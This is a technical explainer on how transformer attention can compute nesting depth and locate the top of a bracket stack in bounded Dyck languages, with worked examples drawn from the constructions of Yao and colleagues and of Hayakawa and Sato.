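# How transformers match nested brackets: stack-like attention and depth tracking in bounded Dyck languages

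## What is a bounded Dyck language, and what must a transformer work out to handle one?

A Dyck language is the set of all bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly. With round and square brackets, `( [ ] )` belongs to the language, but `( [ ) ]` does not, because the round pair closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. A bounded Dyck language also limits how deeply the pairs may nest.

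Researchers use these languages to study transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Nested brackets are about the simplest strings with the layered structure of sentences and computer programs, and a person can work out the right answer at every position by hand.

### Grammar and depth

In formal language theory a language is just a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket pairs, so its alphabet has 2k symbols. A short grammar generates it. For k = 2 the grammar is:

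`X → ε | ( X ) X | [ X ] X`

Here ε is the empty string. The rule allows X to become either nothing or a pair of brackets with one valid string inside it and another after it. We can build `( [ ] )` by replacing X with `( X ) X`, replacing the inner X with `[ X ] X`, and erasing the remaining X's.

The depth at position i, written d_i, is the number of open brackets still unmatched after reading that position:

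d_i = (open brackets in positions 1 to i) − (closing brackets in positions 1 to i)

An opening bracket of any type raises the depth by one, and a closing bracket of any type lowers it by one. A closing bracket therefore has a depth one lower than its matching opening bracket, and any network that pairs the two by comparing depths must account for this difference.

Dyck-(k,D) is the set of strings in Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with m in place of D, to study recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. Recognizing Dyck-k can require unlimited memory, but the depth bound makes Dyck-(k,D) a regular language, which a machine with a finite number of states can recognize. For example, with k = 2 and D = 3 there are only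 15 possible sequences of unmatched open brackets: the empty one, two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three.

### Checking a string with a stack

The textbook way to check a bracket string uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. The procedure reads the string from left to right and pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. At each closing bracket, it pops the most recent item and compares the types. The string fails if the types differ, if a closing bracket arrives when the stack is empty, or if anything is left on the stack at the end. For a bounded language, it also fails if the stack ever holds more than D items.

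The height of the stack is the depth. The stack top is the most recent open bracket not yet matched, and its type determines the only closing bracket allowed next.

A counter can replace the stack when there is only one bracket type, but not when there are two. The strings `( [ ] )` and `( [ ) ]` both have depths 1, 2, 1, 0, but only the first is valid. The general reason, which Merrill (2021) gives in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, is that the number of memory states a counting machine can reach grows polynomially with string length, while Dyck-k with two or more types needs exponentially many.

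The table below shows how the stack changes over the prefix `( [ ] [ ( ) ]`, with k = 2 and D = 3. Position 0 holds a start token, which serves as the stack top when the stack is empty.

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Stack, bottom to top | Position of stack top | Permitted next symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | empty | 0 | `(` `[` or end of string |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
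| 2 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | 2 | `(` `[` `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
| 4 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | 4 | `(` `[` `]` |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | `( [ (` | 5 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | `( [` | 4 | `(` `[` `]` |
| 7 | `]` | 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |

At position 5 the depth has reached the bound, so no further bracket may open. At position 7 the top of the stack is the very first bracket, six places back, because all the brackets in between are already matched. Such a gap can be arbitrarily long even with D = 2, since any number of short pairs can sit between a bracket and its partner.

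### Recognition and generation

A network might perform two tasks on these strings. Recognition means deciding whether a whole string is valid. Generation means predicting which symbols may come next after a prefix. A recognizer must reject the seven symbols in the table as a complete string, since one round bracket is still open. A generator should treat them as a valid prefix and predict `(`, `[` and `)` as the possible next symbols.

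A network outputs probabilities, so generation needs a more careful definition. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model generates a language if, for some threshold ε above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which the model gives every symbol a probability of at least ε, given the symbols before it. They apply the threshold to each symbol because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, use a stricter definition, in which the model must approximate the true next-symbol probabilities to any desired accuracy.

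A model that generates a language in the threshold sense can serve as the basis for a recognizer, but generation and recognition are easy to confuse when comparing theory with experiment. Formal language theory mostly concerns recognizers, while language models are trained to predict the next symbol. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) treats this as a mismatch in the research literature and instead trains networks directly as yes-or-no classifiers.

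For generation in Dyck-(k,D), the permitted symbols follow from three cases:

- at depth 0, any opening bracket may come next, or the string may end;
- at a depth between 0 and D, any opening bracket may come next, or the closing bracket that matches the stack top;
- at depth D, only the closing bracket that matches the stack top may come next.

At each position, a generator therefore needs to know only whether the depth is 0 or D and which type of bracket is on top of the stack. It does not immediately need the rest of the stack, or the exact depth when that is strictly between 0 and D. But the brackets lower in the stack matter later. After position 6 in the table, the square bracket at position 4 is on top again, and the network has to be able to find it.

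A recognizer must check that every closing bracket in the string matches its opening bracket, that the nesting depth stays between 0 and D throughout, and that the final depth is 0.

### Why researchers study bracket languages

One reason to study Dyck languages is that sentences contain dependencies that nest like brackets, such as the agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a whole clause. Around 1960, Chomsky and Schützenberger published a theorem that makes this link precise for context-free languages, which linguists and programmers commonly use to describe nested syntax. They showed how to obtain any such language from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that also belong to a chosen regular language and then rewriting the symbols.

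Real sentences do not nest very far, however. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, examined 119 real examples, from seven European languages, of clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses. The deepest written cases had three levels, and speech had practically no multiple embedding. Textbook examples like "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" did not occur. This is the main argument for bounding depth, and it suggests that D can be small. Theorists also bound depth because several kinds of transformer provably cannot handle unlimited depth.

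Program code contains literal brackets. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older language models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, on completing lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. Every model was perfect when the line needed one or two. Most did poorly on three and four, and all the GPT-2 models tested scored 0% on four. The lines used a single bracket type, so the only difficulty was counting.

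The other big attraction of Dyck languages is that the right answers are known. We can calculate the depth and the stack top at every position in a bracket string, then look for them inside the network. When a network reads a novel, nobody can say for certain which internal quantities it ought to compute. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose the Dyck setting because it lets them check both measurements of the network and deliberate interventions on it against an explicit ground truth.

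### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each symbol into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It usually combines this with a positional encoding, more numbers that depend only on the symbol's position. The original transformer computed these numbers with sine and cosine waves. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses the single number i/n for position i in an input of length n.

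The vector at each position then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds its results to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Later layers can read what earlier layers write to it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it contains one or more heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors at every position from the residual stream:

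- a query, which represents what the position is looking for;
- a key, which represents what the position has to offer a search;
- a value, which is the content that the position hands over.

To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j. This gives a score s_ij (most implementations also divide by a constant). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

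a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors, Σ_j a_ij v_j. A generator also needs a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without it, a network in training could attend to the symbol it was supposed to predict.

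The other block is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, replaces negative numbers with zero and applies a second linear map. Small networks of this kind can compute "and" and "or", and can check whether two bracket types are the same.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Its usual purpose is to keep training stable, but hand-built networks for brackets can also use it to remove an unwanted common factor.

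After the last layer, a final linear map and another softmax convert the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next symbol.

### Hard, softmax and uniform attention

A head's weights can be sharp or spread out. In the first three symbols of the example, `( [ ]`, the stack top at position 3 is the round bracket at position 1. Suppose a head at position 3 gives the three positions scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the value is 1 for a round bracket and 0 for a square one. The correct output would be 1, meaning the stack top is round.

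| Kind of attention | Weights on `(`, `[`, `]` | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |

Hard attention returns only the value at the highest-scoring position. Softmax attention also mixes in values from other positions. Uniform attention ignores the scores and returns the average value, which here is the share of round brackets so far. This average cannot pick out one bracket, but it reflects the whole prefix, which counting requires. A softmax head produces uniform attention when all its scores are equal.

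Hard attention is an idealization that makes proofs easier, but theorists have to specify what happens when scores tie. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that pick the leftmost winner and others that split the weight equally among the winners. A softmax head can never give a visible position a weight of exactly zero, but it can come very close. The error depends on the gap between the top score and the rest, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, and larger queries widen that gap. Multiplying the three scores above by ten raises the weight on position 1 from 0.67 to about 0.99995. On a computer with limited precision, a wide enough gap makes the leftover weights round to zero, so softmax and hard attention give the same weights. Stack-like attention is the pattern in which a head puts nearly all its weight on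 the current stack top.

A transformer has no stack to push to or pop from, and DuSell and Chiang (2023) observe in *Stack Attention* that the architecture appears to have no explicit mechanism for nesting of arbitrary depth. Yet Yao and colleagues trained small transformers that predict closing brackets in bounded Dyck languages almost perfectly, so attention and feed-forward blocks must be able to do what a stack does in some other way.

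## How can attention compute nesting depth?

An attention head can average over the tokens it attends to, and a network can recover the nesting depth from such an average, even though the head cannot keep a running count of unmatched brackets. Yao and colleagues use this idea in the first layer of a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck-(k,D). The second layer uses the depth to find the top of the stack.

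### Averaging the brackets

In this construction, the vector at each position starts with four parts:

- a label for the bracket type, written in binary, which takes 5 bits for 20 types;
- an openness bit o_i, which is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one;
- the position encoding i/n;
- two empty slots, which will hold the depth.

The first layer has two heads. One attends from each position only to itself, and simply carries the existing information forward. The other computes depth. Its query and its key are both the number 1 at every position, which makes its attention uniform. The value at position j is 2o_j − 1, which comes to +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing bracket. Position i therefore receives the average of the first i values:

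(1/i) · Σ_{j≤i} (2o_j − 1) = d_i / i

The sum on the left is the depth d_i. For the running example `( [ ] [ ( ) ]`, the head produces these results:

| Position | Symbol | Value | Depth d_i | Head's output d_i/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `[` | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `]` | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `[` | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | `(` | +1 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 6 | `)` | −1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7 | `]` | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |

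Positions 3 and 6 have the same output, 1/3, although their depths are 1 and 2. Positions 1, 3 and 7 all have depth 1, but their outputs are 1, 1/3 and 1/7. A later layer that compared these outputs directly would pair up the wrong brackets, so the network has to undo the division by the position i.

The attention step itself can't avoid dividing the depth by the position, because attention weights add up to 1. An average of +1s and −1s always lies between −1 and 1, however deep the nesting. *The Transformer Cookbook* lists a count divided by the position as a very common way for transformer constructions to store whole numbers.

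The table leaves out the start token. Yao and colleagues set its openness bit to 1 because the second layer must be able to treat it as the stack top when the stack is empty. But the formula 2o_j − 1 would then count it as an extra opening bracket. Their equation for the average omits the start token, but they don't explain how the network would exclude it. Hayakawa and Sato solve this by coding openness as +1, −1 or 0, giving the start token 0, and marking it with a separate bit.

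The start token still takes a share of the attention, so the average becomes d_i/(i + 1). Positions 3 and 6 now have different averages (1/4 and 2/7), but positions 1 and 5 both average 1/2 despite having depths of 1 and 3. The average therefore still doesn't determine depth, and the solution is the same with either denominator.

### Undoing the division

A standard feed-forward network cannot exactly multiply d_i/i by i to recover d_i, because it computes piecewise linear functions and the product of two varying inputs is not piecewise linear. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a recipe that approximates multiplication, but it requires a curved activation function.

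Yao and colleagues use layer normalization instead, because it removes any factor that all of a vector's entries share. This requires a second number with the same unwanted factor, and the natural choice is 1/i. They assume that 1/i comes from either an extra position encoding or an extra head. A head with uniform attention can supply it if its value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. Strictly, this gives 1/(i + 1), which matches the depth head's denominator when that head also attends to the start token.

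The conversion then takes five steps:

1. A linear map combines d_i/i and 1/i into four numbers: d_i/i, (D + 2 − d_i)/i, and the negatives of both. It sets all other entries to zero.
2. Layer normalization divides these numbers by their common scale. The factor 1/i cancels.
3. The feed-forward network replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the two negative copies.
4. The residual connection adds back the original vector, restoring the bracket type, openness and position that step 1 had set to zero.
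5. One more feed-forward layer rescales the two surviving numbers and moves them into the empty depth slots.

The negative copies are there because layer normalization also subtracts the mean. Each number and its negative sum to zero, so the mean is already zero and the subtraction changes nothing.

The two numbers left at the end are the cosine and sine of an angle θ(d_i), where

θ(d) = arctan( d / (D + 2 − d) )

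After normalization, the two numbers form a vector of length 1 whose direction depends on the depth and the fixed bound D, but not on the position. With D = 3, step 1 gives 1/3 and 4/3 at position 3 of the example, and 1/3 and 1/2 at position 6. The averages are equal, but the second numbers differ, so the directions differ too. Position 7 gives 1/7 and 4/7, which have the same ratio as the numbers at position 3, so normalization produces the same vector for both positions.

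| Depth d | d/(5 − d) | Angle θ(d) | Depth vector (cos θ, sin θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1/4 | 14.0° | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 2 | 2/3 | 33.7° | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 3 | 3/2 | 56.3° | (0.55, 0.83) |

In many standard transformers, layer normalization acts on the whole residual stream, so the bracket type and other unrelated entries would affect the scale. *The Transformer Cookbook* notes that the trick needs normalization to act only on selected entries, and suggests adding a linear map before it to mask the rest. The construction here does this by placing the normalization inside the feed-forward network, after the linear map in step 1.

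Hayakawa and Sato use the same unusual placement of normalization, and they tested whether it harms an ordinary language model. They trained four models of 124 million parameters, once each, and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On WikiText-103, the unusual placement scored 19.17, compared with 19.11 and 19.44 for the two standard placements and 21.25 without normalization. On OpenWebText, it was slightly worse than both standard placements (21.32 compared with 20.82 and 20.83). The unusual placement is therefore workable at that size, but one training run per model is too few to settle small differences.

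### Why a vector works better than a number

Even if the network could recover d_i as a plain number, that number would work poorly for matching brackets. An attention score is a product of a query and a key. Suppose the query at position 7 is its depth, 1, and the keys are the depths of the earlier positions. The scores are then 1, 2 and 3 for depths 1, 2 and 3, so the head attends to the deepest bracket instead of the one at the same depth. If the query's depth is 0, every score is 0 and the head cannot distinguish the positions.

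Vectors of length 1 do not have this problem. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when they point in the same direction, which here means that the depths are equal.

How far below 1 the score falls for unequal depths matters, because softmax attention only separates scores that differ by enough. Yao and colleagues state that for unequal depths the dot product is below 1 − 1/(10D²). We can derive a bound of this kind as follows. Write N for D + 2, and r_d for √((N − d)² + d²), so that the vector for depth d is (N − d, d)/r_d. For two depths d < e, the sine of the angle between their vectors is

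sin(θ(e) − θ(d)) = [(N − d)e − d(N − e)] / (r_d r_e) = N(e − d) / (r_d r_e)

Neither r_d nor r_e can be larger than N, and e − d is at least 1, so the sine is at least 1/N. The dot product is the cosine of the same angle, and therefore

cos(θ(e) − θ(d)) ≤ √(1 − 1/N²) ≤ 1 − 1/(2N²)

The gap is at least 1/(2(D + 2)²), which is larger than 1/(10D²) for every D ≥ 2. For D = 1, direct calculation gives a smallest gap of about 0.106, which is also larger than 1/(10D²) = 0.1.

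Depths 0 and 1 are always the closest pair. Their gap is about 0.030 when D = 3 and 0.004 when D = 10, so the separation shrinks roughly as 1/D². A gap of 0.030 is too small to use directly, because softmax would give the correct depth only about 3% more weight than its neighbor. The second layer therefore multiplies the dot product by 20D² before comparing positions.

### One direction for each depth

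A bounded language has only D + 1 possible depths, so another option is to encode depth as a vector with one entry for each possible depth. With D = 3, depth 2 would be (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 for equal depths and 0 for unequal ones, and this gap stays at 1 however large D becomes.

A feed-forward network can build these vectors from the same two ingredients, d_i/i and 1/i. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a small circuit that tests whether a number x is zero, with a tolerance t:

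max(x + t, 0) − 2·max(x, 0) + max(x − t, 0)

The result is t when x is zero, and 0 when x is at least t away from zero. To test for depth c, the network sets x = (d_i − c)/i and t = 1/i. At position 6 of the example, the test for depth 2 gives 1/6 and the tests for depths 0, 1 and 3 give 0. Layer normalization can then remove the factor of 1/i, as before.

Orthogonal vectors use D + 1 entries of the vector at each position to represent depth, whereas the angle uses two. As a compromise, *The Transformer Cookbook* describes almost orthogonal vectors, whose dot products with one another are small but not exactly zero. The number of entries they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of items to tell apart. The saving hardly matters for the depths found in natural sentences, where D + 1 is about four.

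Trained networks seem to learn something like the averaging method, but how they encode depth is less clear. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(20,10) and found that the first layer spread its attention broadly to compute depth, much as in the hand-built version. They then reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions. The predictions stayed almost the same on bracket structures from the training data, which suggests a code more compact than one direction for each of the 11 depths. But on new structures the reduced model's predictions differed considerably from the original's, so the full code must contain more than those four dimensions.

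### Using only a causal mask and a start token

The construction so far relies on a position encoding of i/n and builds the bound D into its weights. Hayakawa and Sato show that neither is necessary. Their network has no position encoding. It computes both position and depth from the causal mask, which lets later positions attend to more symbols, and from the start token, which every position can attend to.

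The first layer recovers position. It gives the start token a constant score a and every other symbol a score of 0. Writing c for exp(a), the softmax weights at position i are:

- c/(c + i) on the start token;
- 1/(c + i) on each of the i brackets.

The head outputs the total weight on the start token, c/(c + i), and the total weight on everything else, i/(c + i). Normalization removes the shared denominator and leaves a unit vector at the angle arctan(i/c). This angle grows with i, so it can serve as a position encoding that the network computes itself. The construction uses a simpler form of normalization, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and does not subtract the mean.

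The second layer recovers depth with the same attention weights. Only the values change, to +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for the start token. The head's two outputs are c/(c + i) and d_i/(c + i), and normalization turns them into a unit vector at the angle arctan(d_i/c).

Setting a = 0 makes c = 1, and attention becomes uniform. In the running example, position 3 then gives 1/4 and 1/4, and position 7 gives 1/8 and 1/8. Both pairs give an angle of 45°, the direction for depth 1. Position 6 gives 1/7 and 2/7, for an angle of 63.4°, the direction for depth 2.

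Because D does not appear in these formulas, the same weights work for Dyck-k with no depth bound. However, the angles get closer together as they approach 90° with increasing depth. With c = 1, the dot product for depths 9 and 10 is only about 0.00006 below 1. If the depth bound is known, a larger c can separate the deeper levels more. With c = 10, the same dot product is about 0.0014 below 1. With no bound, no single choice of c keeps all depths well apart, and Hayakawa and Sato assume numbers of unlimited precision.

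A third layer completes the generator by finding the bracket type that may close next. The table compares this construction with earlier ones, including one by Wen and colleagues (2023) that also uses no position encoding. "O(log k)" means the width grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of k.

| Construction | Task | Language | Layers | Width | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
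| Yao and colleagues | generation | Dyck-(k,D) | 2 | O(log k) | i/n |
| Yao and colleagues | generation | Dyck-k | 2 | O(log k) | i/n, i/n³ and n |
| Wen and colleagues | generation | Dyck-(k,D) | 2 | O(k²D²) | none |
| Hayakawa and Sato | generation | Dyck-k | 3 | O(log k) | none |
| Yao and colleagues | recognition | Dyck-(k,D) | 3 | O(log k) | i/n |
| Hayakawa and Sato | recognition | Dyck-k | 5 | O(log k) | none |

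The logarithm comes from writing the bracket type in binary. For 20 types and a maximum depth of 10, k²D² is 40,000 while log₂ k is a little over 4, although these are growth rates, not actual widths. The figures also exclude the final map that produces the answer, which in a generator needs one output for every symbol in the alphabet, however narrow the earlier layers are.

The start token gives the network a fixed reference against which to measure everything else. Hayakawa and Sato also study networks without one. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so an average over its visible symbols is its own vector. If all symbol vectors have the same length and the first two symbols differ, every later average is shorter, so the first position is still distinguishable. Under assumptions of this kind, they prove that a seven-layer network can generate the strings whose first two symbols differ,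 and that a nine-layer network can recognize Dyck-k with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

### What recognition adds

A generator handles only valid prefixes, whereas a recognizer must also check that the depth stays in range throughout and ends at zero. A recognizer that checked only the final depth would wrongly accept `) (`, whose depth falls to −1 before returning to 0.

Yao and colleagues build the range check into the first feed-forward network. Before converting the depth into an angle, the network replaces d_i with an adjusted number:

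- 0, if d_i is negative;
- d_i + 1, if d_i is between 0 and D;
- D + 2, if d_i is greater than D.

The network adjusts the depth in three rounds, each of which adds or subtracts a value and sets any negative result to zero. Every quantity in the calculation is scaled by 1/i, so the network doesn't have to compute the unscaled depth. Under the angle formula, an adjusted value of 0 gives 0° and D + 2 gives 90°, while every permitted depth gives an angle in between. The network sets an error bit when the sine of the angle is exactly 0 or 1.

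In Hayakawa and Sato's recognizer, the extra layers mostly compare bracket types. A closing bracket's depth is one lower than its partner's, so the third layer computes vectors for both d_i and d_i + 1. The fourth layer uses the vector for d_i + 1 to check each closing bracket against its partner, and the fifth combines the results and tests whether the final depth is zero.

The check at each position is reliable only if everything before it was valid, because an earlier error can cause later brackets to be matched incorrectly. Combining the checks still gives the right result. If every check passes, they are all reliable. If any fail, the earliest failure comes after a valid prefix, so that check is reliable and the network is right to reject the string.

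### One type of bracket

With a single bracket type, a recognizer needs only the depth checks. If the depth never goes below zero, every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match it, and any match is of the right type. If the final depth is zero, no opening bracket is left unmatched.

The network does not even have to undo the division by i. The sign of d_i/i is the same as the sign of d_i, and one is zero exactly when the other is. A two-layer recognizer for Dyck-1 can therefore work as follows:

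1. The first layer computes d_i/i by uniform attention, and its feed-forward network computes max(−d_i/i, 0), which is positive only where the depth is negative.
2. The second layer averages these warning values over the whole string. The network accepts if the average is zero and the last position's own d_n/n is also zero.

For `( ) ) (`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The final depth is zero, but the negative depth at position 3 gives an error value of 1/3. The average over the four positions is therefore 1/12, and the network rejects the string. These error values become very small in long strings, so this method also depends on numerical precision. With a depth bound D, the network needs 1/i again because it has to compare d_i/i with D/i.

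Generation is just as simple: with no depth bound, the permitted next symbols depend only on whether d_i/i is zero.

According to Yao and colleagues, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal showed in 2020 that softmax attention with a causal mask and no position encoding can handle Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. Hayakawa and Sato's network handles Dyck-2 without position encoding, so the negative result must depend on other details of the architecture.

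Keeping a separate count for each bracket type recognizes Shuffle-Dyck, a language in which each type balances on its own but the types may cross. Hayakawa and Sato give a three-layer recognizer for it. Separate counts are not enough for Dyck-2 because they accept `( [ ) ]`, where both counts stay nonnegative and end at zero. Rejecting this string requires comparing bracket types.

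## How can a head find the nearest unmatched open bracket and check its type?

To compare bracket types, a network first has to find the right bracket to compare with. In the two-layer generator that Yao and colleagues built, a head in the second layer does this with the depths from the first. It relies on this rule:

The stack top at position i is the latest opening bracket j, with j ≤ i, whose depth d_j equals d_i.

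### Why the rule works

Let t be the position of the true stack top in a valid prefix with at least one unmatched bracket. We need to show that t has depth d_i and that no later opening bracket has the same depth.

The stack has height d_t just after bracket t is pushed. The brackets below t stay on the stack until t is popped. Since t is on top at position i, the stack again consists of t and those same brackets, so d_i = d_t.

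Bracket t also stays on the stack from position t to position i, so the depth never falls below d_t in between. Any opening bracket after t therefore raises the depth to at least d_t + 1, so t is the latest opening bracket with depth d_i.

An opening bracket that already has its partner can also have depth d_i, but it is always older than the unmatched one. Suppose bracket m has depth d_i and its partner has already arrived. The partner lowered the depth to d_i − 1, so a later opening bracket must have raised it back to d_i by position i. That later bracket has the same depth as m.

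In the running example `( [ ] [ ( ) ]`, the depth at position 6 is 2. The opening brackets at positions 2 and 4 also have depth 2. Position 3 closes the bracket at position 2 and lowers the depth to 1, and position 4 raises it to 2 again. The rule correctly selects position 4.

The rule has to exclude closing brackets because position 6 is a closing bracket with depth 2 and comes after position 4. When the current symbol is an opening bracket, the rule selects that symbol, since it is now the top of the stack.

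The rule also works like a memory with numbered cells. Each opening bracket writes its type into the cell numbered by its depth, and the stack top is the last type the prefix wrote into cell d_i. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes how Merrill and Sabharwal used a similar lookup, also based on normalized vectors, to retrieve the last value written to a given position on a simulated Turing machine's tape.

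### The query, key and value

The head has to turn the rule into a single score for each position. Write u_i for the depth vector (cos θ(d_i), sin θ(d_i)) from the first layer, to distinguish it from the number d_i. The openness bit o_j is 1 for an opening bracket or the start token, and 0 for a closing bracket. The head then uses:

- the query (20D²·u_i, 1, 2) at position i;
- the key (u_j, j/n, o_j) at position j;
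- the whole vector at position j as the value, including the code for the bracket type.

The query and the key each contain four numbers, because a depth vector has two entries. Their dot product is the score:

s_ij = 20D² (u_i · u_j) + j/n + 2o_j

Each term handles one part of the rule:

- The depth term, 20D² (u_i · u_j), equals 20D² when the depths are equal. When they differ, the dot product is below 1 − 1/(10D²), so the term is more than 2 points lower.
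- The openness term, 2o_j, gives opening brackets 2 points more than closing brackets.
- The position term, j/n, favors later positions. It never exceeds 1.

A closing bracket, or any bracket at the wrong depth, scores at least 2 points less than an opening bracket at the right depth, and being more recent adds back at most 1 point. The position term therefore only decides between opening brackets at the right depth, where it selects the most recent one.

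With D = 3, the factor 20D² is 180. The table shows the scores for position 6 of the running example, with n = 7.

| Position j | Symbol | Depth | Depth term | Position term | Openness term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 149.8 | 0 | 2 | 151.8 |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 169.5 | 0.14 | 2 | 171.7 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 180 | 0.29 | 2 | 182.3 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 169.5 | 0.43 | 0 | 169.9 |
| 4 | `[` | 2 | 180 | 0.57 | 2 | 182.6 |
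| 5 | `(` | 3 | 166.2 | 0.71 | 2 | 168.9 |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 180 | 0.86 | 0 | 180.9 |

Position 4 has the highest score, so hard attention returns its vector. Only positions 2 and 4 score above the threshold of 20D² + 1, which is 181 here. In general, the symbols that score above this threshold are exactly the opening brackets at the right depth.

The head needs all three terms here. Without the depth term, position 5 would score highest, although position 6 has just closed the bracket there. Without the openness term, position 6 would attend to itself. Without the position term, positions 2 and 4 would tie.

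The same score also works when the stack is empty. Every opening bracket has a depth of at least 1, so at depth 0 the start token is the only symbol with both the right depth and an openness bit of 1. Closing brackets that emptied the stack earlier also have depth 0, but they don't get the 2 points for openness.

### Hard attention and softmax

Position 4 scores only 2/7 higher than position 2. That is enough for hard attention but not for softmax, whose weights depend on the size of the difference. With the scores in the table, softmax puts about 52% of the weight on position 4, 39% on position 2 and 9% on position 6.

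The mixture is harmless in this example because positions 2 and 4 both hold square brackets. If the prefix were `( ( ) [ ( )` instead, the depths would be the same, and so would the weights at position 6. The stack top would still be the square bracket at position 4, but it would now share the attention weight with round brackets at positions 2 and 6. The head's output would be 52% square and 48% round, which gives the next block almost no information about the type.

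Longer strings make this worse. Two opening brackets at the same depth can be only two positions apart, so their scores may differ by only 2/n. In a string of 1,000 symbols made up of short pairs, `( ) ( ) ( )` and so on, the last opening bracket is the top of the stack at its own position. It receives only about 0.3% of the softmax weight, because the 499 earlier opening brackets have almost the same score. Multiplying every score by 10 raises its share to about 2%.

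Yao and colleagues call the whole network a soft-attention network in their theorem, but they specify a hard-attention head for its second layer. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes the Dyck-k construction as a mixture of soft attention and average-hard attention, which splits the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

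The original paper's appendix describes a way to replace hard attention with softmax, which is to multiply the scores by a factor of order n log(nD) and then round the attention weights to multiples of 1/(Cn), where C is a large constant. However, this covers only the paper's other construction, which has more layers and uses hard attention throughout. The proof for the two-layer network therefore leaves out a step.

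We can fill this in with a result from Yang and colleagues. It concerns scores of the form s_j + j/(2n), where s_j may have ties but every losing value is at least 1 below the best. Halving the score above gives exactly this form, with

s_j = 10D² (u_i · u_j) + o_j

An opening bracket at the right depth has s_j = 10D² + 1, and every other symbol has at most 10D². By this result, if the values lie between 0 and 1, multiplying the original scores by 3n keeps the softmax output within 4e⁻³, or about 0.2, of the hard-attention output.

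After this multiplication, the score drops by at least 3 for every position of distance from the winner. The weights of the competitors therefore shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, and their total stays small however long the string is. In the running example, 3n is 21:

| Scores multiplied by | Weight on position 4 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 38.9% | 9.3% |
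| 7 | 88.1% | 11.9% | under 0.001% |
| 21 | 99.75% | 0.25% | under 0.001% |

A feed-forward network can remove the remaining error, because the type code consists of zeros and ones. Yang and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 2·max(x − 1/4, 0) − 2·max(x − 3/4, 0)

which returns 0 for any x up to 1/4 and 1 for any x from 3/4 upwards. With the multiplier, the share of weight on square brackets in `( ( ) [ ( )` is 0.9975, which the function rounds to 1. Without the multiplier, the share is 0.52 and the function returns 0.54, so rounding alone does not solve the problem.

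*The Transformer Cookbook* gives a more general recipe that assumes only a minimum gap between the highest score and all the others. For a gap of 2/n, the multiplier is (n/2)·ln(8n), which is about 4,500 when n = 1,000, compared with 3,000 here. It is larger because it has to work even when every other score is just below the highest.

Either way, the multiplier grows with the length of the string, so no fixed value works for all lengths. A designer who knows the maximum length can build the multiplier into the weights. Otherwise the softmax needs a scaling factor that depends on the length, which Yang and colleagues call temperature scaling. Applying this factor to the whole network would not affect the depth-counting head in the first layer, because its equal scores stay equal after scaling.

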